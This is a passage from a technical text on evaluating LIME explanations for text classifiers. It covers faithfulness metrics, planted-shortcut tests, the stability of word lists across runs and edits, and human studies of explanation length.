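In the ten-word review, the three strongest supporting words, "great", "not" and "bad", explain why the classifier called the review positive. But the R squared for this list is 0.751, and adding "acting" barely changes it. The list also omits "slow", which has the second-largest effect in the full fit. If the program refitted the surrogate to the three words, the weights of "not" and "bad" would fall from 0.098 to 0.061, because they would absorb some of the negative effect of "slow" and "weak".

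Ranking by size is safer when the user wants to find errors or to know how contested a prediction was. A score of 0.65 can result from strong words on both sides or from supporting words alone, and a list of only supporting words doesn't show which. If the display has room only for supporting words, the program should take them from the full fit and leave their weights unchanged.

The user also has to check which class LIME is explaining. If the classifier had labeled the review negative and LIME explained its default class, "positive", a list of supporting words would contain the evidence against the prediction.

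## Testing whether the short list is faithful to the classifier

The R squared that LIME returns with an explanation usually rises with K, but it measures the fit over thousands of perturbed texts. A user who reads "great, slow, weak" wants to know whether those three words account for the score of the example review. Researchers test this either by explaining a classifier whose important words they already know, or by changing the text according to the list and measuring how the score changes.

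### Recovering words the classifier is known to use

In their 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues trained sparse logistic regression models and decision trees on 1,600 book reviews and 1,600 DVD reviews. They limited the classifiers so that at most ten words could affect any one prediction. They then explained another 400 reviews of each kind with K = 10 and measured recall, the share of the words the classifier used that appeared in the explanation. LIME's average recall was above 90% for both classifiers on both sets of reviews. A greedy method, which repeatedly removes the most influential word until the prediction changes, did much worse on the decision trees, because changing one word often has no effect on a tree's output.

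The result supports a narrower claim than Ribeiro and colleagues' conclusion that LIME's explanations are faithful. K was equal to the largest number of words a classifier could use, so the list always had room for all of them. Including irrelevant words also did not lower recall. If a classifier used four of the words in a review, a list of ten could contain those four and six irrelevant ones and still have a recall of 100%.

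The ten-word review is an extreme case, since a list of ten words has perfect recall even if the weights are random. For a review with 100 distinct words, a random list of ten would find a tenth of the right words on average, so 90% recall is far better than chance. But it doesn't show whether the right words would have been in the top three or the top five. Recall also drops by the same amount whether the list misses the most influential of the right words or the least influential.

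Precision, the share of listed words that the classifier uses, would have reflected the errors. For the example review, it is 100% for every K up to 6 and falls to 60% at K = 10, when the list includes the four ignored words. Ribeiro and colleagues also chose LIME's settings by cross-validation and used three times the default number of perturbed texts, so users who keep the defaults may get less accurate lists.

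### Removing the reported words, or keeping only them

For most classifiers nobody knows the right words. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label, proposed two measures that need only the classifier's scores. If x is the text, r is the set of reported words and f is the probability of the predicted class, then

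comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

Large comprehensiveness is good because the classifier became less confident without the words, and small sufficiency is good because the words alone produced nearly the same score. The example review scores 0.65, and the table gives both measures for four possible lists.

| Reported words | Score without them | Comprehensiveness | Score with only them | Sufficiency |
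|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0 |
| great, slow, weak | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| great, slow, not | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| great, not, bad | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.85 | −0.20 |

Adding "slow" and "weak" to "great" makes the list worse on both measures. Both words count against the prediction, so deleting them cancels part of the drop from deleting "great". Three words drawn at random from the review would have an average comprehensiveness of 0.15, which is better than the 0.10 for "great, slow, weak". LIME still returns this list under the largest-weights rule when all perturbed texts count equally, and its R squared of 0.81 is higher than the 0.75 for "great, not, bad".

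The low comprehensiveness doesn't mean the explanation is wrong. In the full fit, the weights of "great", "slow" and "weak" add up to a predicted drop of 0.094, close to the actual drop of 0.10. Comparing the predicted and actual changes is a fairer test of a list whose words push in both directions. It can also show the distortion from refitting. After LIME refits the surrogate to these three words, their weights add up to 0.21, about twice the actual drop.

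Comprehensiveness is negative when removing the listed words makes the classifier more confident. DeYoung and colleagues call this counterintuitive, which is fair if the list is supposed to give reasons for the prediction. But a list of reasons against the prediction should have a negative score. For example, a list containing only "slow" and "weak" has a comprehensiveness of −0.25, and both words are reasons against the prediction.

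If a classifier adds up one effect per word, the two measures always sum to the total effect of all the words, which is 0.35 here, so either can be calculated from the other. The sum changes only if words interact. The list "great, slow, not" has a sum of 0.55 because it separates "not" from "bad", so the review loses the "not bad" bonus in both tests.

Redundant words have the opposite effect. In the version of the review with both "great" and "superb", either word alone is enough to add the 0.35. The list "great" therefore has a perfect sufficiency of 0, but its comprehensiveness is also 0, so it fails that test completely. In the original review, the list "not" does better on comprehensiveness, at 0.20, but its sufficiency of 0.35 is no better than an empty list's.

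Neither measure necessarily improves as K grows. If we add words in order of absolute weight, comprehensiveness for K = 1 to 6 is 0.35, 0.20, 0.10, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.35, and sufficiency is 0, 0.15, 0.25, 0.25, 0.05 and 0. The six-word list contains every word the classifier uses, but it scores the same on both measures as "great" alone.

*Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) normalizes both measures to make different classifiers easier to compare. It divides by the drop in score when the whole text is blanked out, which is 0.35 for the example review. The comprehensiveness of "great" becomes 1 and that of "great, slow, weak" becomes 0.29. The paper also treats a negative drop as zero, so "great" and "great, not, bad" tie on sufficiency. The normalization is unstable when a classifier gives a blank text almost the same score as the full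 one, because the divisor is then close to zero.

### Averages over several list lengths

Both measures require a choice of K. DeYoung and colleagues either set K to the average length of the passages people had marked in each dataset or averaged each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

In the ten-word review, only the last three percentages amount to at least one whole word, giving K = 1, 2 and 5. Average comprehensiveness is 0.28 when the words are ranked by the size of their weights, 0.50 when the most supportive words come first, and 0.13 when the order is random. The average therefore depends heavily on how the program sorts the words, and it leaves out the low point at K = 3.

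For long documents, the average over the five lengths is a poor measure of the short list a user sees. The film reviews in ERASER average 774 tokens, so the lengths range from about 8 tokens (the top 1%) to 387 (the top 50%). Only the shortest is close to LIME's default of ten words.

DeYoung and colleagues used these averages to compare LIME with two methods that use the classifier's internals. One uses gradients, which measure how much the score changes when a word's numerical representation changes slightly, and the other uses attention. The table covers the five datasets on which the classifier was based on BERT. Each cell gives comprehensiveness first, then sufficiency.

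| Dataset | LIME | Gradient | Attention | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.058 / 0.330 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.034 / 0.122 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.213 / −0.079 | 0.077 / 0.064 | 0.036 / 0.052 | 0.029 / 0.081 |
| CoS-E (commonsense questions) | 0.223 / 0.143 | 0.124 / 0.226 | 0.080 / 0.217 | 0.072 / 0.224 |
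| e-SNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | 0.437 / 0.389 | 0.180 / 0.472 | 0.105 / 0.583 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

LIME did best on both measures for all five datasets. It also did best on one of the two remaining datasets, where the classifiers were older and performed poorly. On CoS-E, LIME's ranking matched the words people had marked less well than a random ranking did, so judging LIME by human agreement would have led to the opposite conclusion.

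LIME has an advantage in this comparison because it fits its weights to the classifier's scores on texts with missing words, and the tests also use scores on such texts. If missing words distort those scores, LIME's weights reflect the distortion, which the tests then measure as faithfulness. Even so, LIME doesn't always lead. On MultiRC, Chrysostomou and Aletras found it more comprehensive than a method that combines attention with gradients, but on SST, a dataset of short film-review sentences, they found it less comprehensive.

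Their results also show a drawback of shorter lists. When they let the length vary from text to text, up to the fixed length they had used before, the lists became shorter on average. LIME's normalized comprehensiveness stayed between 0.9 and 1.1 times its previous value on four datasets, while its sufficiency fell to between 0.7 and 1.0 times. Removing a few words may cause most of the drop in the classifier's confidence, even when those words are too few to support the prediction by themselves.

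### The objection that the altered texts are unnatural

Fragments such as "great slow weak" cause the same problem in testing an explanation as in making one. If deleting words lowers the score, those words may have been a real reason for the prediction, or the score may have dropped because the remaining text is broken.

The length of the list determines which measure uses the less natural text. Suppose a review has 200 words, all different, and K is 10. Comprehensiveness leaves 95% of the review in place, but sufficiency leaves only 5%. A short list therefore makes the text fairly natural for comprehensiveness but very unnatural for sufficiency. At the 50% length in ERASER, both tests remove half the words.

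One reply is to retrain the classifier on texts with the words removed, so that it gets used to such texts. Hooker and colleagues introduced this for images in 2019 as ROAR ("remove and retrain"). Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted it to text by replacing words with a mask token. They mask the 10% of tokens ranked most important in each text, train a new classifier, and repeat this with larger percentages, up to 90%. If the explanations are faithful, the new classifiers should perform worse than classifiers trained on texts with random words masked.

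A failure is hard to interpret when a text contains the same information twice. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a method might correctly report "great" because the classifier relies on it. A classifier retrained without "great" can learn to use "liked" and perform just as well. Madsen and colleagues address this by recalculating the explanations after each round, so that "liked" should move to the top of the list and be removed next. They tested attention and three gradient-based methods on eight datasets and two kinds of classifier, and no method was consistently the most faithful.

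They didn't test LIME, probably because it would have needed too many queries. With its default settings, LIME uses 5,000 queries to explain one sentence, so explaining all 6,920 sentences in the SST training set would take 34.6 million queries for each round of retraining.

Retraining also changes what the test measures. The developer wants to know whether the deployed classifier relies on "great", but retraining shows only whether the dataset contains other evidence of the label. Removing words can also leak the labels. If a program removes the words that support the correct label from every training text, the remaining words point towards the wrong label, and a new classifier can learn to predict the opposite of what they suggest.

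Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoid repeated retraining by preparing the classifier for masked tokens during fine-tuning. Models like BERT are pretrained with about 12% to 15% of tokens masked, but the tests mask anywhere from none to all of them. Half of the texts in each fine-tuning batch are left intact. Each text in the other half is given its own masking rate between 0% and 100%, and that share of its tokens is masked at random.

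They applied this training to RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on 16 datasets. It performed as well on ordinary texts as before, though training sometimes took up to twice as long. Without the new training, the classifier did worse on fully masked texts than a program that always picks the most common class, which is direct evidence that masking can produce misleading scores. They also compared the classifier's internal activations on masked test texts with those on masked validation texts. With the new training, the two were nearly always similar.

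One way to score an explanation method is to mask the most important 10% of tokens, recalculate the explanation, and repeat until every token is masked. The score compares the loss of performance with the loss from random masking. A score of 0% means the method is no better than random, and 100% means that performance falls at once to the level of a fully masked text. On SST-2, the two-class version of SST, leave-one-out scored 171% when the most supportive words were masked first, but only 55% when words were ranked by the absolute value of the same numbers. A simple gradient method scored 40%.

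A score above 100% is possible because removing only the supporting words can lower the classifier's output more than removing every word does. The example classifier gives an empty text 0.30, but it gives the review without "great", "not" and "bad" 0.10. The 171% and 55% scores came from the same leave-one-out measurements, so the gap between them shows how much the sorting rule matters in tests of this kind.

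This comparison of nine methods did not include LIME either, though leave-one-out and another masking-based method did best overall. An advantage of the approach is that the classifier being tested can also be the one deployed. But only someone who trains the classifier can prepare it in this way, so a user cannot use the approach to test LIME on somebody else's black-box classifier.

A third option, softer removal, is to blank out part of a word's numerical representation instead of deleting the word, removing more of it for words with larger weights. The classifier then receives a text closer to the original. This too requires access to the classifier's inner workings, and it may understate a word's effect because the part that remains can still influence the classifier.

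### Planted shortcuts

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) still used neural classifiers, but set up the test so that the right answer was known. They invented tokens that never appear in ordinary text, inserted them into copies of real texts, and labelled the copies according to a rule. They added these examples to each dataset, enlarging it by 20%, and trained classifiers on the result.

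They used three rules. In the first and simplest, one token determines the label. In the second, the label token must appear together with a context token. In the third, the ordered-pair rule, the text contains two tokens, and the one that comes first determines the label. Real classifiers learn similar rules, such as relying on "3 out of 10" in a film review and largely ignoring the rest of the text.

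Bastings and colleagues confirmed that the classifiers had learned the rules by testing them on new texts in which only the planted tokens predicted the label. These classifiers were at least 99.7% accurate, while classifiers trained on the original data were 50% accurate. The planted tokens must therefore be the most important ones to the classifiers that learned the rules, even if a reader would consider other words more important.

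They set K to the number of tokens in the rule, one or two, and measured precision. At this length precision equals recall, so every wrong token lowers the score, whereas the 2016 test left spare places in the list where mistakes went unpenalized. The table gives the precision of LIME with 3,000 perturbed texts and of a gradient method. The LSTM is an older kind of neural network that reads a text word by word.

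| Texts and rule | LIME, LSTM | Gradient, LSTM | LIME, BERT | Gradient, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, single token | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SST-2, token in context | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| SST-2, ordered pair | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| IMDb reviews, single token | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| IMDb reviews, token in context | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| IMDb reviews, ordered pair | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
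| Toxic comments, single token | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Toxic comments, token in context | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Toxic comments, ordered pair | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

LIME nearly always found a single planted token but was much less reliable with two. This fits the earlier result that LIME gives each word of a required pair only about half the credit, which makes it easier for other words to outrank one of them. On BERT, the gradient method was about as good as LIME at finding a single token and better with every two-token rule. On the LSTM, it never beat LIME. Its precision there for two-token rules was about 0.5, which is what a method would get if it always found one token and missed the other.

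LIME's precision also depended on its settings. For the ordered-pair rule in IMDb reviews, its precision on BERT rose from 0.44 with 100 perturbed texts to 0.70 with 1,000, but only to 0.71 with 3,000. In these tests, LIME replaced words with the token for unknown words. Deleting words instead, as LIME does by default, gave lower precision on average.

Precision at two is the same whether the missing token was third on the list or fiftieth. Bastings and colleagues also report the mean rank, which is the average list length needed to include every planted token. For two-token rules in toxic comments on BERT, the gradient method in the table had a mean rank of 2. A common variant, which averages the parts of the gradient instead of measuring its overall size, had a mean rank of 70 or more. Someone using that variant with K set to 10 could see one planted token and miss the other.

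The results come from one training run per classifier, and the planted tokens are easier to isolate than natural shortcuts made of ordinary words. Madsen and colleagues add, in their work on retraining, that a classifier may behave very differently on texts with a shortcut than on texts without one. If a method finds planted tokens, that is therefore good evidence that it can find similar flaws, but weaker evidence that it explains ordinary predictions faithfully.

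### Deletion tests on clinical notes

In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) tested LIME on hospital discharge summaries. They trained ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, on 467 summaries from patients with kidney stones to predict whether a patient's stay was longer than the median. For 20 of the summaries, they removed LIME's top ten tokens one at a time and recorded the classifier's confidence.

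Removing the first one or two tokens usually caused a sharp drop. After three or four, further removals made little difference. Removing random tokens had a weaker, more gradual effect, so the top of LIME's list contained words that mattered. Miok and colleagues conclude that the rest of the list contributes little and that showing all ten words leads people to overinterpret it.

The flat part of the curve could also occur because LIME ranked the tokens by the size of their weights, regardless of sign. Some removals would then lower the confidence and others would raise it, so the average over 20 summaries could be flat even though individual tokens still had an effect. In the example review, removing words in this order takes the score from 0.65 to 0.30, then up to 0.45 and 0.55, then down to 0.35. Separate curves for supporting and opposing words would show whether this is the cause.

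The 200 tokens in the 20 lists included many underscores, numbers and function words such as "no", "and" and "Your". After Miok and colleagues filtered these out, the most frequent tokens were medical terms such as "pain", "blood" and "cystoscopy". They regard the function words as a weakness of LIME, but this is a judgement about plausibility, and the classifier may use these words. "No" can reverse the meaning of a symptom, and underscores could be informative if they mark deleted personal details, since a longer stay may leave more details to delete. Filtering the list could therefore remove evidence of a flaw in the classifier that an explanation should reveal.

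Miok and colleagues also wrote an artificial note about a woman with chest pain and made 500 perturbed versions of it. The classifier gave 86 of them (17%) a probability above 0.75 for a long stay, including some that were nearly meaningless. They call this a fundamental flaw in methods that work by perturbation. But we would expect a fragment to score high if the classifier relies on a few words and the fragment still contains them. Even before any words were removed, the note was also unlike the training data, which covered only patients with kidney stones.

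### A comparison on fake-news classifiers

Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski (2026), in *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, compared LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients on two classifiers that separate true news articles from fake ones, an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN), which detects short runs of words. To remove a word, they replaced it with the padding symbol that normally fills the empty space after a short text.

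| Method | LSTM, comprehensiveness | LSTM, sufficiency | CNN, comprehensiveness | CNN, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.007 | 0.508 | 0.173 | 0.226 |
| SHAP | 0.086 | 0.491 | 0.127 | 0.399 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.014 | 0.503 | 0.287 | 0.201 |

SHAP did best on the LSTM and worst on the CNN, where Integrated Gradients did best. Siwek and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every classifier, which agrees with the planted-shortcut results. However, the methods did not get equal amounts of computation, since SHAP used only 100 perturbed texts per article and LIME used about 1,000.

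The LSTM figures are also hard to reconcile with one another. LIME's comprehensiveness was only 0.007, but the average drop as its top words were removed one by one was 0.44. The formula for comprehensiveness uses the probability that an article is true, whichever class the classifier predicted. When the classifier predicts that an article is fake, removing the words behind that prediction raises this probability, which counts as a negative drop. Positive and negative drops could have cancelled out, but the paper doesn't give the results by class that would confirm this.

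Siwek and colleagues also counted how many of the top words they had to remove to change the label. With LIME, the average was about 10 words for the LSTM and 5 for the CNN, and the other methods gave similar numbers. So the same articles can need lists of different lengths for different classifiers. Both networks are older types than transformers such as BERT, which most developers now use for text. Siwek and colleagues leave transformers to future work.

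## Testing whether the same list comes back

A list that does well in a deletion test may still change when the user runs LIME again. Lists can change for three reasons, and each needs its own test. Seed instability is a change between two runs that differ only in the random draw. Edit instability is a change after a small, harmless edit to the text. Settings instability is a change after the user alters an option such as the bandwidth. Drawing more perturbed texts reduces seed instability, but the effects of edits and settings remain.

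### Two equal weights and four places

In the full fit of the example review, "not" and "bad" both have a weight of 0.098 if all perturbed texts count equally. With 5,000 texts, their weights are typically off by about 0.002, so which one is larger depends on chance.

At K = 4, a ranking by size keeps "great", "slow", "weak" and whichever of "not" and "bad" ranks higher in that run. Two runs have an even chance of producing different lists, and someone who sees only one could conclude that "not" matters and "bad" doesn't. At K = 5, both words appear every time. Quadrupling the sample halves the random error but doesn't break the tie, so it is better not to cut a list between nearly equal weights. At LIME's default bandwidth, both words rank above "weak", so the list is unstable at K = 3 and stable at K = 4.

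The random draw matters in this example only because the surrogate's separate word weights can't reproduce the "not bad" bonus. Without that bonus, the classifier would be exactly linear, and any sufficiently varied sample would give almost the same weights. A low R squared indicates a poor fit, so it is a warning that the list may change. Visani and colleagues name the sampling step as the main source of LIME's instability, while Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, leave the cause open.

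### Measuring the overlap

The Jaccard index divides the number of words two lists share by the number of words that appear in either. If two lists of K words differ by r words, the index equals (K − r)/(K + r). One changed word gives 0.33 at K = 2, 0.67 at K = 5 and 0.82 at K = 10, so a Jaccard index is hard to interpret without knowing K.

The Jaccard index ignores order. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) gives more weight to the top of the list. Burger, Walter and Le (2024), in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, give a version for lists of fixed length, which can be written as

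RBO = (1 − p) Σ pᵏ⁻¹Aₖ + pᴷA_K

where Aₖ is the share of the top k words that the two lists have in common, and the sum runs from k = 1 to K. The user chooses p between 0 and 1, and a smaller p puts more weight on the first few words.

The table gives the calculated averages for two runs on the example review, using 5,000 equally weighted texts and keeping the words with the largest weights.

| K | Jaccard index | RBO, p = 0.9 |
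|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 5 or 6 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The Jaccard index falls at K = 4 because of the tie, and again from K = 7 to K = 9, where LIME selects only some of the four words that the classifier ignores. At K = 10, the index is 1 whatever the weights are, because the list contains every word. At K = 8, any two lists share at least six of the ten words, so even random weights would give an index of at least 0.60. RBO changes less because the disagreements are low in the list.

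Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions*, reran LIME two or ten times on each text and compared the new lists with the original one. The average Jaccard index ranged from 0.81 for RoBERTa on IMDb reviews to 0.97 for a random forest on tweets. For RoBERTa on restaurant reviews, SHAP scored 1.00 and LIME 0.93. But SHAP's lists were less faithful, since removing their words lowered the predicted probability by 0.32 on average, compared with 0.53 for LIME's.

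### What the concentration theorem guarantees

The convergence theorem by Mardaoui and Garreau gives a sample size n that is enough to bring the whole set of LIME's weights within a distance ε of its limiting values, except with probability η. For a classifier that returns a probability, the requirement is

n ≥ 2⁹ · 70⁴ · d⁹ · exp(10/ν²) · log(8d/η) / ε²

At the default bandwidth of ν = 0.25, the exponential is exp(160), or about 3 × 10⁶⁹. For the ten-word review, with ε = 0.01 and η = 0.05, the formula gives a sample size of about 10⁹³ perturbed texts, although the review has only 1,023 different ones.

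Even with a bandwidth so wide that the exponential equals 1, the formula still requires about 10²⁴ texts, although a direct calculation shows that 5,000 are enough for this accuracy. The proof uses a worst-case limit on how much the fitting step can magnify sampling error, and the formula raises this limit to the fourth power. Mardaoui and Garreau suspect that the dependence on d is too pessimistic, because their predictions were no less accurate for a review with more distinct words.

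The theorem proves that the weights converge, but it doesn't show how many texts a user needs to draw. Mardaoui and Garreau's repeated runs are more useful for that. The weights varied greatly with n = 50, stayed close to the predicted values with the default n = 5,000, and clustered more tightly with n = 8,000. A narrow bandwidth of 0.05 seemed to spread them out, which is consistent with the theorem. But Mardaoui and Garreau switched off word selection, so these runs don't show how often a list of K words would change.

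### Reducing seed instability

*S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) sets the number of perturbed texts automatically. (It is unrelated to Gaudel et al.'s s-LIME.) It adds features along the lasso path, and before adding each one, it tests whether the leading candidate would probably still beat the runner-up in a fresh sample. If the result is not significant, it estimates the sample size needed, draws more texts and starts again.

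The same test works for the full-fit weights of "weak" and "not", which differ in size by 0.0044. With 5,000 texts, the random error in this difference is about 0.0022. A new run would have its own error, so the test multiplies 0.0022 by √2, and then by 1.645 for a 5% significance level. The difference is below the resulting threshold of 0.0052, so the order is not yet settled. S-LIME's formula gives a required sample of about 6,800 texts. No sample would be large enough to settle the order of "not" and "bad", and Zhou and colleagues set an upper limit on the sample size for such cases.

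The S-LIME paper tests the method on a random forest that classifies breast tumours from 30 measurements. LIME used 1,000 perturbed inputs and S-LIME used up to 10,000. The table gives the average Jaccard index over 20 repetitions.

| K | LIME | S-LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 |

LIME chose the same two leading features in every run, but their order varied. An index of 0.61 at K = 1 means one of them came first in 15 of the 20 runs and the other in five. S-LIME's remaining instability at K = 5 comes from two features with nearly equal effects.

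For two patients, LIME's index on a neural network that predicts sepsis from 600 inputs was between 0.17 and 0.37, and S-LIME's was between 0.78 and 1.00. But S-LIME could use up to 100,000 perturbed inputs and LIME only 1,000, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the test and how much from the larger sample. None of these experiments used text.

BayesLIME, which Slack and colleagues proposed in 2020, estimates a range of plausible values for each weight. Zhou and colleagues regard S-LIME as a counterpart that doesn't require prior assumptions about the weights. In the example, an ordinary 95% interval would run from about 0.094 to 0.101 for both "not" and "bad". A user who saw both intervals would know not to trust the order of the two words. But the intervals cover only sampling error, so a narrow interval doesn't mean the weight is faithful.

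GLIME, which samples mostly nearby texts, can also reduce the error. For the ten-word review at the default bandwidth, the proximity weights make 5,000 texts about as informative as 3,100 equally weighted ones. Sampling as GLIME does would give all 5,000 equal weight and reduce the random error by roughly a fifth, but it wouldn't break a tie either.

For short texts, it is simpler to score every possible perturbed text once and weight each by how often LIME would have drawn it. A text with 12 distinct words has 4,095 possible perturbed texts, fewer than the 5,000 queries LIME makes by default. The fit then involves no chance, and the program only needs a rule for breaking exact ties between words.

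### Changing the settings

LIME can converge to a different list when its settings change. For the example review at K = 4, the list includes both "not" and "bad" at the default bandwidth, but at a very wide bandwidth "weak" replaces one of them. The two lists have a Jaccard index of 0.60 however many texts LIME draws. Each list is correct for its own bandwidth, as were the positive and negative weights for the word "came".

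Burger and colleagues varied the number of perturbed texts between 1,000 and 7,000 and compared the results with those for the default of 5,000. The average similarity was 82% for short posts, 84% for descriptions of symptoms and 71.5% for film reviews, which were much longer. Changing the sample size also means drawing a new sample, so these figures combine instability from the changed setting with instability from the random seed. Burger and colleagues criticize an earlier study of text edits for using only 500 perturbed texts, which made LIME look less stable than it is.

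### Edits that keep the prediction

Burger and colleagues also wrote XAIFooler, a program that searches for small edits to a text that change its explanation. It leaves the top words of the original explanation alone and tries near-synonyms for other words, one at a time. It keeps a replacement if the RBO between the old and new explanations falls, the predicted class stays the same, and the meaning scores as similar enough on an automatic measure. In one description of symptoms, it replaced "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently", and "joint", from "joint pain", fell from third place to eleventh in the explanation.

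The tests used ELI5's version of LIME and three neural classifiers. The table gives the share of the top words that stayed at the top, as a range across the classifiers.

| Texts | Top words compared | Rerun on the same text | Random replacements | XAIFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5 | 0.82–0.83 | 0.78–0.84 | 0.72–0.75 |
| Symptoms | 3 | 0.76–0.88 | 0.77–0.85 | 0.67–0.74 |
| Short posts | 2 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.72–0.79 | 0.71–0.78 |

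Rerunning LIME on unchanged film reviews lost 17% or 18% of the top five words, and XAIFooler's edits lost 25% to 28%. Nearly two thirds of the loss after editing could therefore come from LIME's random seed. Edits made more difference in the short posts, but XAIFooler could replace three words in those posts, which averaged only eleven words, so the edits were large. Random replacements changed the explanations for these posts almost as much, though they also changed the meaning more.

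A change in the explanation may also be correct. Suppose someone replaces "acting" with "performances" in the example review. The classifier gives the new word no weight, so the score falls from 0.65 to 0.60 and the label stays positive. "Acting" correctly drops off the six-word list, because the classifier doesn't treat the two words as synonyms. XAIFooler requires only that the class stay the same, so the changed explanations it finds can reflect changes in the classifier's behaviour.

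In an example from Burger, Walter and Le's 2024 paper, replacing "play" with "toy" in "while i play tennis" raised the weight of "tennis" from 0.04 to 3.04 and moved it from seventh place to first. Sampling error is unlikely to cause such a large change. The classifier may have reacted to the odd phrase "toy tennis", and an accurate explanation would have to reflect that.

### How the similarity measure changes the verdict

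An attack on a prediction succeeds when the label changes. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) points out that an attack on an explanation has no such end point, so researchers have to decide how different two explanations must be for the attack to count as successful. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, counted an attack as successful when the similarity between the explanations fell below a threshold. They ran the search on batches of 50 texts with several similarity measures and thresholds. The table gives the success rates for symptom descriptions classified by DistilBERT.

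| Measure | Threshold 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Weighted Jaccard | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Kendall | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At a threshold of 50%, LIME looks almost completely unstable by the Jaccard index but almost completely stable by the weighted version. Lowering the threshold to 30% reduces the Jaccard success rate from 98% to 6%. Burger and colleagues conclude that the standard Jaccard and Kendall measures are of limited use and that RBO is a good compromise, although the user has to choose p.

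The Kendall result probably comes from the paper's formula. Kendall's tau normally counts the pairs of words whose order is reversed, but this formula counts the positions where the two lists differ. If the last word of a list moves to the top, every other word shifts down one place, and the lists no longer match at any position.

Replacing a word also lowers the similarity automatically, because the old word can't appear in the new explanation. In one example, "vomit" became "puked" and both words ranked third, but the standard measures count them as unrelated. *Quantifying True Robustness* (2025) gives partial credit for synonyms and reports consistent results across three ways of scoring them. Partial credit is reasonable for judging whether a reader would notice a difference, but less suitable for testing faithfulness, since "vomit" may affect a classifier's output even if "puked" does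 not.

### A procedure for checking a list

A user who wants to rely on a short list can check it in the following way.

1. Run LIME at least ten times with different seeds, keeping the text and settings the same. Fixing one seed makes the list reproducible but only hides the instability.
2. Report how often each word appears in the top K, next to its weight. Ten runs give only a rough figure, because a word that makes the list 80% of the time still has an 11% chance of appearing in all ten.
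3. If words near the cut come and go, combine the perturbed texts from all the runs and fit the surrogate again. Ten runs of 5,000 supply 50,000 texts without any new queries, which reduces the random error to about a third.
4. If the order is still uncertain, increase n further or move the cut to a wider gap. With equally weighted texts, the example review has wide gaps after the second, fifth and sixth words. If the display has room for only four, it should mark "not" and "bad" as tied.
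5. To test an edit or a new setting, compare the change in the list with the usual change between seeds. For an edit, also check whether the classifier's score has moved.

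## How many words help the reader

How many words a reader needs depends on what they use the list for. For the example review, "great" is enough to guess that the classifier chose "positive". Someone who wants to know how deleting "acting" would change the score needs six words, because "acting" ranks sixth by size of weight. Adding words can also mislead a hurried reader. The list "great, slow, weak" has one word for the prediction and two against it, so a reader who counts the words instead of adding their weights would guess "negative".

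Researchers have tested explanations by asking people to guess a model's output, catch its mistakes, choose between two models, or repair a model. Only some of these experiments varied the length of the explanation.

### Guessing the classifier's output

*Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) tested lists of 10 and 20 words from LIME and other methods. Crowd workers saw a text with the listed words highlighted and guessed how a neural network had classified it. The texts were film reviews, which the network sorted into positive and negative, and newsgroup posts about Christianity or atheism. Workers could read the whole text, and their instructions included cases where the network was wrong. The film reviews received 8,100 judgements from 445 workers, and the posts received 7,200 from 406 workers.

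The table gives the share of correct guesses, averaged over all the judgements for each method and length.

| How the highlighted words were chosen | Films, 10 words | Films, 20 words | Posts, 10 words | Posts, 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| LIME, 500 perturbed texts | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| LIME, 5,000 perturbed texts | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
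| Leave-one-out | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

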